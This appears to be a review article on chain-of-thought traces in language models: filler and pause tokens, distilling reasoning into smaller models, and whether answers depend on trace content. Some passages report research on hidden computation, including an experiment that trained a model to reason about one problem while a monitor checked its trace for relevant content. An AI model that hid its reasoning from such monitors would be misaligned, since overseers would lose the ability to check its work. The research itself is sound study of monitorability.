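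Filtering also does little harm when the teacher can produce far more solutions than the student needs, even if it removes some good steps. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (NVIDIA, 2025) generated 1.2 million solutions that mixed mathematics with code, and kept 15,000 after removing wrong answers and pointless uses of code.

A more precise filter would remove only the bad steps from a trace. *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried this with customer-service style agents, whose traces consist of rounds of thought, action and result, repeated until the agent replies. Deleting the incorrect rounds from the training data improved most of the models considerably. They also needed fewer rounds, with the average for a 70-billion-parameter model falling from 3.6 to 2.9.

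## Filler tokens: traces with no content

Traces that end in wrong answers usually still contain some correct reasoning, but even a row of dots, which contains none, can raise accuracy. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small model to solve an arithmetic puzzle perfectly with dots in place of steps, while models that answered immediately got two thirds of the problems right. The small model learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples contained real steps of a particular kind. Several much larger models have since turned out to benefit from filler without special training, with gains ranging from a point or two to about 30 points, depending on the task.

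### What an extra position adds

Almost all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and update it in a fixed number of layers. This process can be viewed as a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer, starting at the bottom. Each cell computes a new vector from the vectors in the row below, using its own column and the columns to its left. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the top of the last column.

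Each filler token adds a position where the model can do computation relevant to the question, and the position that produces the answer can use the results. With K tokens in the question and M filler tokens after it, each layer computes K + M vectors instead of K. Filler tokens don't add layers, though. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, each has to happen in a later layer, so a four-layer model has room for about four such steps, however many filler tokens it has.

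Writing out the steps avoids this limit. When a model writes "36", a result from the top of the grid goes back in at the bottom as a new token, and the next step can use all the rows again. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Think before you speak* that a trace of M written tokens in a model with L layers allows roughly M × L operations in sequence. Dots that the model writes itself also go back in at the bottom, but they are all the same, so they carry no result.

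In an early test of commercial models, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) found that producing unrelated text, such as "a b c d e", before the answer didn't help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. GPT-4 similarly failed to decode ciphers with asterisks in place of letters. The model's limited depth can't easily explain that failure, because decoding one letter doesn't require knowing the others. It apparently hadn't learned to use filler tokens.

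### Three inputs that cancel out

Pfau and colleagues chose 3SUM because extra columns ought to help with it. The task is to determine whether any three inputs in a list add up to zero. Each input is a short row of digits, and the sum keeps only the last digit in each place, so 7 + 2 + 1 counts as 0. Suppose the inputs are A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. One method is to add every pair and look for a third input that brings the total to zero.

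| Pair | Sum | Input that would cancel it | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 70 | 30 | no |
| A + C | 27 | 83 | no |
| A + D | 18 | 92 | no |
| B + C | 97 | 13 | yes, D |
| B + D | 88 | 22 | yes, C |
| C + D | 35 | 75 | yes, B |

The answer is yes, because B, C and D cancel out. No row of the table depends on another row's result, so six dots could process all six rows at once. In one layer, each dot's column adds a pair of inputs. In the next, it checks for a third input that cancels their sum. The answer's column then checks whether any dot found one. A list of 12 inputs has 66 pairs, which takes more dots but no more layers.

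The researchers trained a randomly initialized transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters on 10 million examples. Half of the examples had the pair sums written out before the answer, and the other half had dots in their place. For comparison, they trained models to answer immediately, with five times as many passes through the data.

With six inputs of three digits each, the task was learned both by models that used dots and by models that answered immediately. With 12 inputs, the model using dots scored 100%, while the models that answered immediately scored 66%, which the researchers describe as near random. Writing out the sums also gave 100%, so dots improved accuracy over answer-only training as much as written sums did. With eight inputs, dots helped only when each input had at least six digits, which suggests that they help once a problem is too big for the network to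 solve without them.

To check that the model was computing something at the dots, the researchers froze everything except the final attention layer and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. On lists of 14 inputs, where the model had trained with 184 dots, accuracy rose steadily as they allowed more dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This fits the method in the table, since 14 inputs have 91 pairs, about half the 184 dots.

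The retrained layer might have been computing the answer itself, using the dots as input. To check this, the researchers repeated the test on a version of the task with ten one-digit inputs, which a model can solve without filler. There, 2% of the dots were enough for 100% accuracy, so the extra dots helped only on problems that required filler.

In a second task, the model had to count the pairs that cancel out in a list where a shift had disguised every digit. The shift appeared only at the end of the list, and each position in the model can read only earlier positions, so the model couldn't undo the disguise while reading the inputs. The best of five runs scored 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with an immediate answer, so filler kept 91% of the gain from written steps. The filler repeated the disguised inputs with dots between them, so it was not completely empty.

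### Which examples taught the model to use dots

The gain from filler tokens required mixed training data. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, with lists of 14 inputs, all three runs stayed at about 71% accuracy, no better than answering immediately. This setup is the closest counterpart to the experiments that corrupted every trace in the training data.

Another experiment mixed dots with a different kind of written trace, which checked whether three inputs cancelled in the first digit and went on to the next digit only if they did. People often solve problems this way, but each step depends on the result of the one before. In eight of nine runs, the model learned nothing useful about the dots. The ninth run scored above 95%, but it still scored 93.0% with a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them.

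A likely reason is that training on dots and answers gives the model only one yes-or-no signal about a computation spread over dozens of token positions. Training on written pair sums gives it a target at each position, and it can presumably compute the same sums when dots replace them. Most human reasoning resembles the step-by-step traces more than the table of pairs, so Pfau and colleagues thought large models would learn to use filler only if ordinary text contained enough examples of parallel reasoning.

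### Why dots can't replace every written step

Pfau and colleagues also give a theoretical argument about which problems filler could help with. The complexity class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer, though their width can grow within limits. The components of these circuits can do simple logic and take majority votes. A transformer with a fixed number of layers is this kind of circuit (given realistic limits on the precision of its numbers), and adding dots only makes it wider. Dots therefore can't enable a transformer to solve problems outside TC⁰, though enough written steps can.

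Suppose someone swaps pairs among five cups 1,000 times, and the task is to give the final order. Following the swaps one at a time takes 1,000 steps. A parallel method works out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on, all at once, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one is left. This takes only ten rounds, but each doubling of the number of swaps adds another round, so a long enough sequence needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform. Most theorists believe that no fixed number of rounds is enough for problems like this, though nobody has proved it. A model that writes down the order after each swap only has to do one easy step at a time.

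Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that an idealised transformer with enough blank tokens can solve every problem in TC⁰, so the limit is exact. Their construction uses one blank for each way of filling in the variables of a logical statement. The 3SUM question has three variables (are there inputs *i*, *j* and *k* that cancel out?), so this general construction needs 12³ = 1,728 blanks for 12 inputs, far more than the 66 pairs of inputs. They also showed that repeating a block of layers more times for longer inputs adds the depth that blanks can't. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) points out that repetition is slower, because the extra layers have to run one after another, while hardware can process extra tokens at the same time.

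The result depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that with a fixed number of bits, transformers with filler tokens reach only AC⁰, a smaller class that does not include majority votes. Reaching TC⁰ requires precision that grows slowly with input length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds the same two classes for several types of attention and model width.

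These theorems describe what a network could compute with the right weights, but Pfau's failed runs show that training may not find those weights. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit. Many everyday problems need only a few sequential steps, and a network with dozens of layers may already have enough depth for them.

### Pause tokens

Goyal and colleagues tested a different design on ordinary language tasks. They added a token, the pause, with its own learned vector. During pretraining on 200 billion tokens of web text, they inserted pauses at random places, up to a tenth of each sequence. During fine-tuning, they put 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer. The loss excluded the pauses, so the model never had to learn to write them, whereas the models in the earlier experiments had to learn to write the corrupted traces.

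A model with a billion parameters did better on eight of nine tasks with pauses in both stages than with no pauses. The largest gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage. It gained 8 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but only 1 point on the word problems of GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. This is roughly what one would expect from more width without more depth, because finding a phrase in a passage involves looking at many places at once, while word problems need steps in sequence. But a model this weak at mathematics isn't a good test of that idea.

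The gains depended on pretraining with pauses. When Goyal and colleagues added pauses only during fine-tuning, the model made smaller gains on about five tasks and got worse on GSM8K. Adding plain periods to the input of an ordinary model had no effect. The researchers suspect that standard pretraining biases a model towards quick answers. They repeated each fine-tuning run five times but apparently pretrained only one model of each kind at each size, so some of the difference could be due to chance in pretraining. They also report results for whichever of 10 or 50 pauses worked better. On GSM8K, accuracy with 50 pauses fell back to its level without pauses.

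Pauses can also make learning faster. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that on a path-finding task, models with pauses after the prompt reached a given accuracy sooner, and more pauses sped up learning further. A model with pauses may therefore be ahead after a fixed amount of training partly because it learns faster, even if a model without pauses would eventually catch up.

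### Large models without special training

In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in online posts that recent commercial models could use filler without being trained to. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that his results covered versions of Gemini and Claude Opus. In the most striking result, counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

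Brauer and colleagues repeated this with two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion). They put dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between the question and the word "Answer:". Five worked examples with the same kind of filler came before the question. The figures are accuracies in per cent, without and with filler.

| Example question | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
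|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| The last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

The equations produced the largest gains, although solving them takes several sequential steps (51, 102, 81, 243, 164). This is consistent with the theory, because a large network can compute such a short chain within its layers. But the result counts against Pfau and colleagues' expectation that plain integer addition would be too simple for large models to benefit from filler.

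Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well. Scrambled sequences gave scores about ten points lower on Mozart-type questions. Filler before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the extra columns need access to the question to be useful.

DeepSeek V3 had the smallest gain: with counting filler, its accuracy on the 1,500 questions about two facts rose by only about three points. It corrected 135 answers that it had got wrong without filler, so the filler must also have turned 80 or 90 right answers into wrong ones.

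In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found more mixed results across 13 models. When the models counted to 100 before multiplying four-digit numbers, the accuracy of nine rose by between 1 and 10 points, and that of the other four fell slightly. On arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% and Gemini 3 Flash from 51.0% to 61.7%, but none of the seven open models clearly improved. One of them was Kimi K2.5, a newer version of Kimi K2 that had gained 15 points on Brauer and colleagues' equations. So a model that benefits from filler on one kind of arithmetic may not benefit from it on another.

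The abstract gives the largest gain as 13 points, but the results include a 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic (61.7% to 91.7%). This figure is much less reliable than the others. The researchers couldn't insert filler into this model's responses themselves, and they warn that selection effects may have influenced its results. The sample also seems to have been small, because a standard error of 3.1 points at 91.7% accuracy corresponds to about 80 problems, whereas most of the other standard errors fit a sample of about 1,000.

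Training did little to strengthen the effect. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B, an open model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only its answers. On multiplication, the model soon used mostly color names, fruits and the NATO alphabet as filler, but filler gave it no lasting advantage at test time. Supervised fine-tuning didn't help either. Pfau and colleagues had a similar failure with dots alone, in a model thousands of times smaller.

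### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues looked for intermediate results inside the models using the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to vectors from earlier layers to see which token each one most resembles. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers correctly, the first number appeared at the first few dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it got the answer wrong, both atomic numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not.

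A vector can resemble a number that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether the vectors at the dots affect the answer. For pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, they copied the stored vectors at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the second run's ranking of possible answers, and became the output in 13% of cases. In a similar test with equations, copying the vectors changed the answer 35% of the time but produced the other question's answer only 6% of the time. The model evidently uses what it computes at the dots, but doesn't rely on that alone.

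Extra computation on the problem can't explain every gain from filler. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-235B, filler still improved multiplication when the researchers blocked attention from the filler positions to everything before them, including the question, so the model couldn't have been computing the answer at those positions. They suggest that filler may change how the model distributes its attention, or shift the answer to a more favorable position. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) attributes gains from meaningless tokens to shifts in the network's internal activations.

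Filler can also change the format of an answer. Qwen3.5-397B, a newer model, multiplied correctly about 90% of the time without filler. After lists of animals or fruits, its accuracy fell to nearly zero because it stopped giving short answers. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a model is doing hidden computation at the filler tokens, and the transplants are much better evidence.

In another test, Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to answer "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd. It did so for 44.5% of the odd products with filler and 33.5% without, and it was just as accurate on the other problems with filler as without. They argue that this requires the model to compute a property of an answer it hasn't produced yet, but the model can tell whether a product is odd from the last digit of each factor. Filler made no significant difference on two harder conditions.

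### Dots and ordinary traces

These results show that positions without content can support useful computation on some tasks, but not that models use the words of an ordinary trace in the same way. Brauer and colleagues compared the two directly on 500 systems of equations and found that DeepSeek V3's computation was organised differently when it could write out steps. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it down.

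Baherwani and colleagues describe the gains from filler as small compared with those from an explicit trace on the same problems. But an ordinary trace provides extra token positions as well as content, as did the swapped logs in the maze experiments, so a model could in principle write about one thing while computing another.

Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to work on one word problem while writing a reasoning trace for another. They gave it two problems at once, had it write a trace for each, and rewarded it for answering the second one correctly. A monitoring model penalised anything in the first trace relevant to the second problem. The model reached 96.5% accuracy by writing an almost empty first trace. Deleting that trace lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored all of the lost accuracy. The drop was therefore not evidence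 of useful work hidden in the trace, because the model had needed only something in that position before it moved on to the second problem.

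## Raw or readable traces for teaching a smaller model

Some models answer better after dots, which give a person nothing to read. Developers often want people to be able to follow ordinary traces, which consist of words, so it matters whether the traces that teach a student model best are also the easiest to read. Bhambri and colleagues compared four kinds of trace and found that the kind that usually produced the most accurate students was the one readers rated worst. But the four kinds also differed in length and content, which could explain the result even if legibility made no difference to the students.

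### Four traces for the same answer

The comparison used the CoTemp dataset again. One question asks which position Thomas Wenski held while he was an auxiliary bishop. The passage gives June 24, 1997 as the date for that position and for the position of titular bishop, so the answer is titular bishop. (The passage also makes him President of Vietnam from 1999 to 2001, which is one of several absurd facts in it.)

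The raw traces came from DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then turned each raw trace into a summary of under 100 words and, separately, an explanation of the answer. The rule-built traces were the correct template traces from the false-step experiments. The table describes the four traces that readers saw for the Wenski question.

| Kind of trace | Approximate length | Content |
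|---|---|---|
| Raw | 270 words | Lists nine other positions with their dates, notices the match, and rules out the rest |
| Explanation | 170 words | Gives the match and the reason the others fail, with guesses about what the user wants |
| Summary | 50 words | Gives the match and two positions that began later |
| Rule-built | 40 words | Gives the label "equal" and the sentence about the titular bishop |

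The rule-built trace never mentions when Wenski became auxiliary bishop. It gives the result of comparing the two dates but not the comparison.

### Accuracy of the students

The researchers fine-tuned four student models: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Raw traces gave the highest accuracy for all of them except Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gained the most. Rule-built traces did worse than summaries and explanations. One of the more readable kinds of trace must have come first for Qwen3-8B, but the researchers don't explain why.

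They plot these scores in a chart, and the text gives only their order. But three of the student models also appeared in the false-step experiments, where training on the same rule-built traces gave lower accuracy than training on answers alone. The most readable traces were therefore worse than no traces, and another kind of trace could beat them without teaching anything beyond what the questions and answers already teach.

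### What the readers thought

For the reader study, Bhambri and colleagues recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They divided the participants into four groups of 25 and showed each group only one kind of trace, for the same five questions. After each trace, participants rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they rated how demanding the task had been, also from 1 to 5.

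| Statement or question | Raw | Summary | Explanation | Rule-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| It helped me see why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It is consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
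| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The researchers label these figures medians, but 25 people giving whole-number ratings can't produce a median of 4.65, so they are presumably averages.

Raw traces came last on every measure. Rule-built traces usually came first, but readers said they understood the summaries just as well, and the summaries took less effort.

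The companion paper by Bhambri and colleagues reports that raw and rule-built traces differed significantly on every measure, but it finds no significant difference in mental demand between raw traces and either summaries or explanations. That is odd, because 4.65 against 2.87 is a very large gap for groups of this size. The paper also gives two different values for one of its test statistics, so its exact significance levels deserve little weight. Still, the gaps in the ratings are wide enough that readers very likely did find the raw traces harder.

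The ratings measure how clear a trace seemed, not whether readers could use it to catch a mistake. One of the five questions asked which positions Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau held while he sat in the Canadian House of Commons. The dataset's answer is Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate. The explanation that readers saw ruled out the Senate position on the ground that nobody can belong to both chambers, so it supported an incomplete answer. Explanations still averaged 4.29 for consistency with the facts, but that average covers all five questions, so it doesn't show whether anyone noticed the mistake.

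### What else differed between the traces

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should choose training traces for accuracy alone and produce explanations for users separately. Their results show that a smaller model can learn poorly from readable traces, but not that readability is the cause.

Length is the most obvious alternative explanation. In the Wenski example, the raw trace is about seven times as long as the rule-built one, and three of the four students learned best from the longest kind of trace. Students also copy the length of their training data, so training on longer traces gives them more tokens to work with at test time. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) found that, on GSM8K word problems, students trained on full traces wrote 189 tokens on average, while those trained on traces with 30% of the tokens removed wrote 134.

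The traces also contained different information. R1 checks each position against the dates in a raw trace, so a student model can learn a procedure from it, while the rule-built trace gives only the results of that procedure. The rule-built trace also follows the same template in every example, whereas R1 varied its wording. Because R1, GPT-4o-mini and a program each write differently, the comparison cannot separate the effect of legibility from the effect of the author.

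Two features of the experiment probably put the raw traces at a disadvantage. The researchers kept only the questions that R1 answered correctly, while the rule-built traces could cover the whole training set. They also limited each training example to 1,024 tokens, including the passage, so the longest raw traces may have lost their endings. Without these restrictions, the raw traces might have led by more.

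These results come from one dataset, on which traces rarely helped. The researchers chose it partly because ordinary people can judge its questions. They suggest repeating the reader study with experts in mathematics or programming. Rule-built traces would be hard to include in such a study because no simple template covers every mathematics problem.

### Holding length or content fixed

A fair test of legibility would use two versions of each trace that have the same facts, the same steps in the same order and the same number of tokens. Readers would need to confirm that one version was easier to follow. One student model would train on each version, and a third would train on answers alone. The first two students would have to write traces of equal length at test time.

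*Compress-Distill* (2026) used language models to compress a teacher's traces and, for comparison, cut off other copies of the traces at the same number of tokens. Students trained on the compressed traces wrote shorter traces themselves, with slightly lower accuracy for students of 8, 9 and 20 billion parameters. Students trained on the cut-off traces did not become as brief, so matching the length of the training traces is not enough to match how much students write. The comparison does not measure legibility.

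Ding and colleagues rewrote traces to put conclusions first and remove self-talk, and their rewrites come closer to keeping the content the same. By their measure of text similarity, 91% of the original passages had a close match in the rewritten version, compared with 18% in a summary. In 31 questionnaires comparing pairs of traces, most people judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and more informative than summaries.

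But the rewritten traces were worse training data than the originals for every student. Average accuracy over four tests of mathematics, programming and science fell by 6 to 12 points for students of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Students trained on many rewritten traces scored lower even than students trained on fewer originals.

This is better evidence than the CoTemp study that a trace can be good for readers but bad for training a smaller model, because so little information was lost. But Ding and colleagues asked which version was more informative, not which was easier to read. They explain the result by saying that a model trained this way has to write each conclusion before working it out, which also has little to do with legibility.

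### Traces that help a weaker model

A person and a small model may also need different things from a trace. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) judged a trace's legibility by whether a weaker model could use it. They gave two small models the first 2% of a trace's steps, then progressively more, and had them finish the problem each time. The trace's score, called transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy across these starting points. A trace should score low if it skips steps that only a strong model can fill in.

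They did this with about 84,000 traces from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third in transfer utility, although its traces were among the longest and most repetitive. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest traces, averaging 686 tokens, and ranked seventh. The rambling style that readers in Bhambri and colleagues' study disliked can evidently help a small model.

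Roytburg and colleagues also report that more accurate models tend to write less useful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the best-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility. This fits gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate of the 12 models, which ranked 11th for transfer utility. But the third and fourth most accurate models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, ranked first and third. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the published rankings for accuracy and transfer utility is only about −0.17, too weak to support a general rule.

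The two small models did not train on these traces, so the scores don't show which traces would make the best training data. The scores also measure legibility in only one of several senses. Jose (2025) had an AI judge look for meaningless text in traces, while other researchers ask whether a person can follow the argument. A trace could pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Why providers show summaries

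Providers of the leading commercial models usually hide the raw trace from users and show a short summary instead. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) attributes this mainly to the fear that a competitor could collect the traces and fine-tune its own model on them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused several other companies of doing this on a large scale. Traces may also reveal private information, or the hidden instructions and safety policies a provider has given its model.

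Zhang and colleagues examined the reasoning summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model. The median summary had 592 tokens, and the hidden trace was typically about four times as long. The summaries are in the first person, usually with bold headings.

A summary like this can read smoothly but contain very little of the work. In an example about vectors, GPT-5.4 mini's summary describes a plan to compute two vectors, set up a proportion and solve the equations, but it includes none of the numbers and garbles the expression for one of the vectors. The calculation appears only in the answer that follows. The 50-word summary about Wenski does contain a complete argument, because only a short one is needed.

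Hiding the traces also limits research. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study because a summary written afterwards isn't comparable with the trace itself.

### What a student learns from summaries

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, and it scored 16.4% on MATH-500. They then used examples from DeepSeek-R1 to train a separate model to write a full-length trace from a question, an answer and a summary. Llama scored 52.4% when fine-tuned on these traces instead of the summaries.

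That gap of 36 points may overstate how much the student learned from the traces. Training on answers can damage a model that is already good at mathematics. It lowered the score of another student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 71.2% to 61.0%, and something similar happened when Li and colleagues deleted the traces and kept the written solutions. If training on summaries damaged the Llama student too, part of the gap comes from that damage, which the longer traces avoided. The invented traces were also much longer than the summaries, so length confounds this comparison, as it does the one on CoTemp.

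Another comparison used examples of reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, much weaker than GPT-5.4 mini. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 19.7% on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, after training on the weaker model's own traces. It scored 31.6% after training on traces invented to fit GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, so it did not simply learn from whichever model supplied the examples.

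The invented traces can't be an accurate record of how GPT-5.4 mini reached its answers, since the model that wrote them had no access to its reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, they could compare invented traces with real ones. The invented traces produced using examples from the weak model and R1's answers and summaries averaged 4,972 tokens, while the real ones averaged 6,131. The overlap between them was 53 on a scale where 100 means identical words. A trace can evidently be useful training data even if it isn't the reasoning that produced the answer.

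In some of these experiments, training on invented traces even worked better than training on the teacher's real ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because real traces contain dead ends, while invented ones usually move straight towards a known answer. If so, tidiness helped, which is the opposite of the CoTemp result. However, *TraceForge* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, notes that the invented traces worked less well for programming and links this to mismatches of style and format.

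Hiding the raw trace therefore makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. The effect on honest users is more certain, because they lose the details they would need to check the reasoning.

### Traces rewritten to teach badly

A provider could instead publish a full trace that makes poor training data, as Ding and colleagues proposed. Their rewriting needed only about 4% more computation than producing the original response. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) impaired students' learning much more in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They had gpt-oss-120b rewrite a 7-billion-parameter teacher's traces so that students would learn less from them, while requiring the text to stay coherent and the answer correct. In the most effective version, a language model repeatedly revised the rewriting instructions based on the accuracy of trial students.

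Students trained on these rewritten traces scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a larger collection of competition problems. Their scores were as much as 61% lower than those of students trained on the original traces. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training lowered accuracy further.

The rewritten responses were correct more often than the originals, by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because gpt-oss-120b fixed some of the teacher's mistakes. Yet students didn't learn better from the rewritten traces, even though these were coherent and had better final answers. This fits the results with shuffled steps, where a correct final answer didn't make up for a trace that the student couldn't learn from.

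These experiments used students with at most 3 billion parameters and trained them only with supervised fine-tuning. The rewriting model was far larger than the teacher it protected. A company with one of the strongest models available would have no stronger model to do the rewriting, so it could not count on the same improvement in its answers.

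## Whether the answer still depends on the trace

Valmeekam and colleagues showed that small maze models can find the right route after writing out a search of some other maze. When a model is trained on swapped traces, its answer probably doesn't depend on the trace's content, because nothing in a swapped trace helps to predict the answer. The same conclusion doesn't follow for models trained on correct traces. In ordinary reasoning models, hiding or altering the numbers in a trace often changes the answer.

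### Invalid, unpredictive or decoupled

Showing that a model's answers don't depend on its traces requires an experiment that changes the traces. It isn't enough to find that the traces are often invalid, or that the model is right about as often after an invalid trace as after a valid one.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) show the difference clearly in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, which shares two researchers with the maze study. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems about, for example, how many organs the animals in a salt marsh have. The trace works out one quantity per sentence, and a program checks each sentence against the problem. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems needed 23 operations.

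The table covers the model trained on correct traces, with 4,096 test problems per row. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Operations | Accuracy | Share of right answers with an invalid trace | Accuracy after a valid trace | Accuracy after an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 96.0% | 32% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 93.7% | 32% |

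On the hardest problems, nearly a third of the right answers came with an invalid trace. Puduppully and colleagues correctly conclude that a right answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems get harder. But validity still predicted accuracy very well. The share of right answers with invalid traces rose because invalid traces went from 1% to 58% of all responses. They also report that the correlation between validity and accuracy drops on larger problems, but the correlations calculated from these counts are 0.59, 0.69 and 0.62, which show no clear trend.

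The invalid traces don't show that the answers were independent of the traces either. On the hardest problems, 750 invalid traces came before right answers. Of these, 384 had correct grammar and arithmetic, and were invalid only because a step didn't match the problem. In 353 of the 384, the step used the wrong quantity but got the right value, or the error disappeared when the model later multiplied by zero. In one trace, for example, the model adds 7 to the number of an owl's cells instead of its organs, but both numbers are zero. A model that took every number from its trace would still get these problems right.

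The researchers also scrambled the tokens in roughly the first 30% of sentences in each training trace and left the rest intact. The resulting model wrote scrambled openings too, so none of its traces were valid. It still scored 74.9% on problems with 15 operations, compared with 24.7% for a model trained only on answers, so traces that are never valid can apparently help a model a lot.

### What training on swapped traces teaches

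Let X be a problem, Y its correct answer and T the trace that goes with them in the training data. Swapping picks T without regard to X or Y, so P(X, Y, T) = P(X, Y) × P(T). It follows that

P(Y | X, T) = P(X, Y) P(T) / (P(X) P(T)) = P(Y | X)

Given the problem, the trace adds no information about the answer. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model's probabilities towards those in the training data, so a model that matched them perfectly would give the same answer whatever the trace contained.

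A correct trace usually contains the answer, so the best way to predict Y is often to copy it from T. Training on correct traces therefore encourages a model to use their content, while training on swapped traces encourages it to ignore them. For this reason, the accuracy of a model trained on swapped traces is weak evidence of how a model trained on correct traces gets its answers.

The derivation describes an ideal model, and real training may not produce one. In the maze experiments, each maze kept the same wrong trace for all four passes through the data, so a network could have memorised which plan followed which trace, though this wouldn't help with new mazes. The derivation also concerns only the content of the trace. A model trained on swapped traces may still need the extra token positions for computation, as some models use filler dots.

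Other kinds of corruption don't make T independent of X and Y. Bhambri and colleagues took their false facts from the right passage, and Li, Cao and colleagues shuffled the steps but kept the ones that lead to the answer. A trace that ends in a wrong answer predicts that answer almost perfectly. Training on these traces is therefore more likely to teach a model to use their contents.

Later reinforcement learning could also restore some of the answer's dependence on the trace. The reward isn't based on whether the trace resembles the training data, so a model trained on swapped traces could learn to put useful information into its trace in a form that a validity checker doesn't detect. Nobody has shown that this happened in the maze models.

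Puduppully and colleagues also trained a swapped model on iGSM, using new problems throughout, so it had no fixed pairs to memorise. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Operations | Correct traces | Answer-only | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 6 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 89.2 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 84.6 | 66.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 58.2 | 36.6 |
| 12 | 100.0 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 24.7 | 19.9 |

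The swapped model did well on short problems and badly on long ones, as expected of a model that has to work out everything from the question. Always answering zero would score about 15%. Over the whole range of training difficulty, the model scored 81.7%, compared with 87.6% for answer-only training, so the retained gain measured from that baseline is −48%. The paper's abstract calls 81.7% high accuracy, but most of the test problems were short. Swapped traces helped the small maze models enormously, but here training on them was worse than training on answers alone.

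Two of the paper's examples suggest that the swapped model's answers didn't come from the content of its traces. The model wrote almost the same trace, about canned peas and canned broth, for a problem about sharks and a problem about newts. The two traces differed only in the letters naming the quantities, and every number in them was zero, but the model correctly answered 11 and 7.

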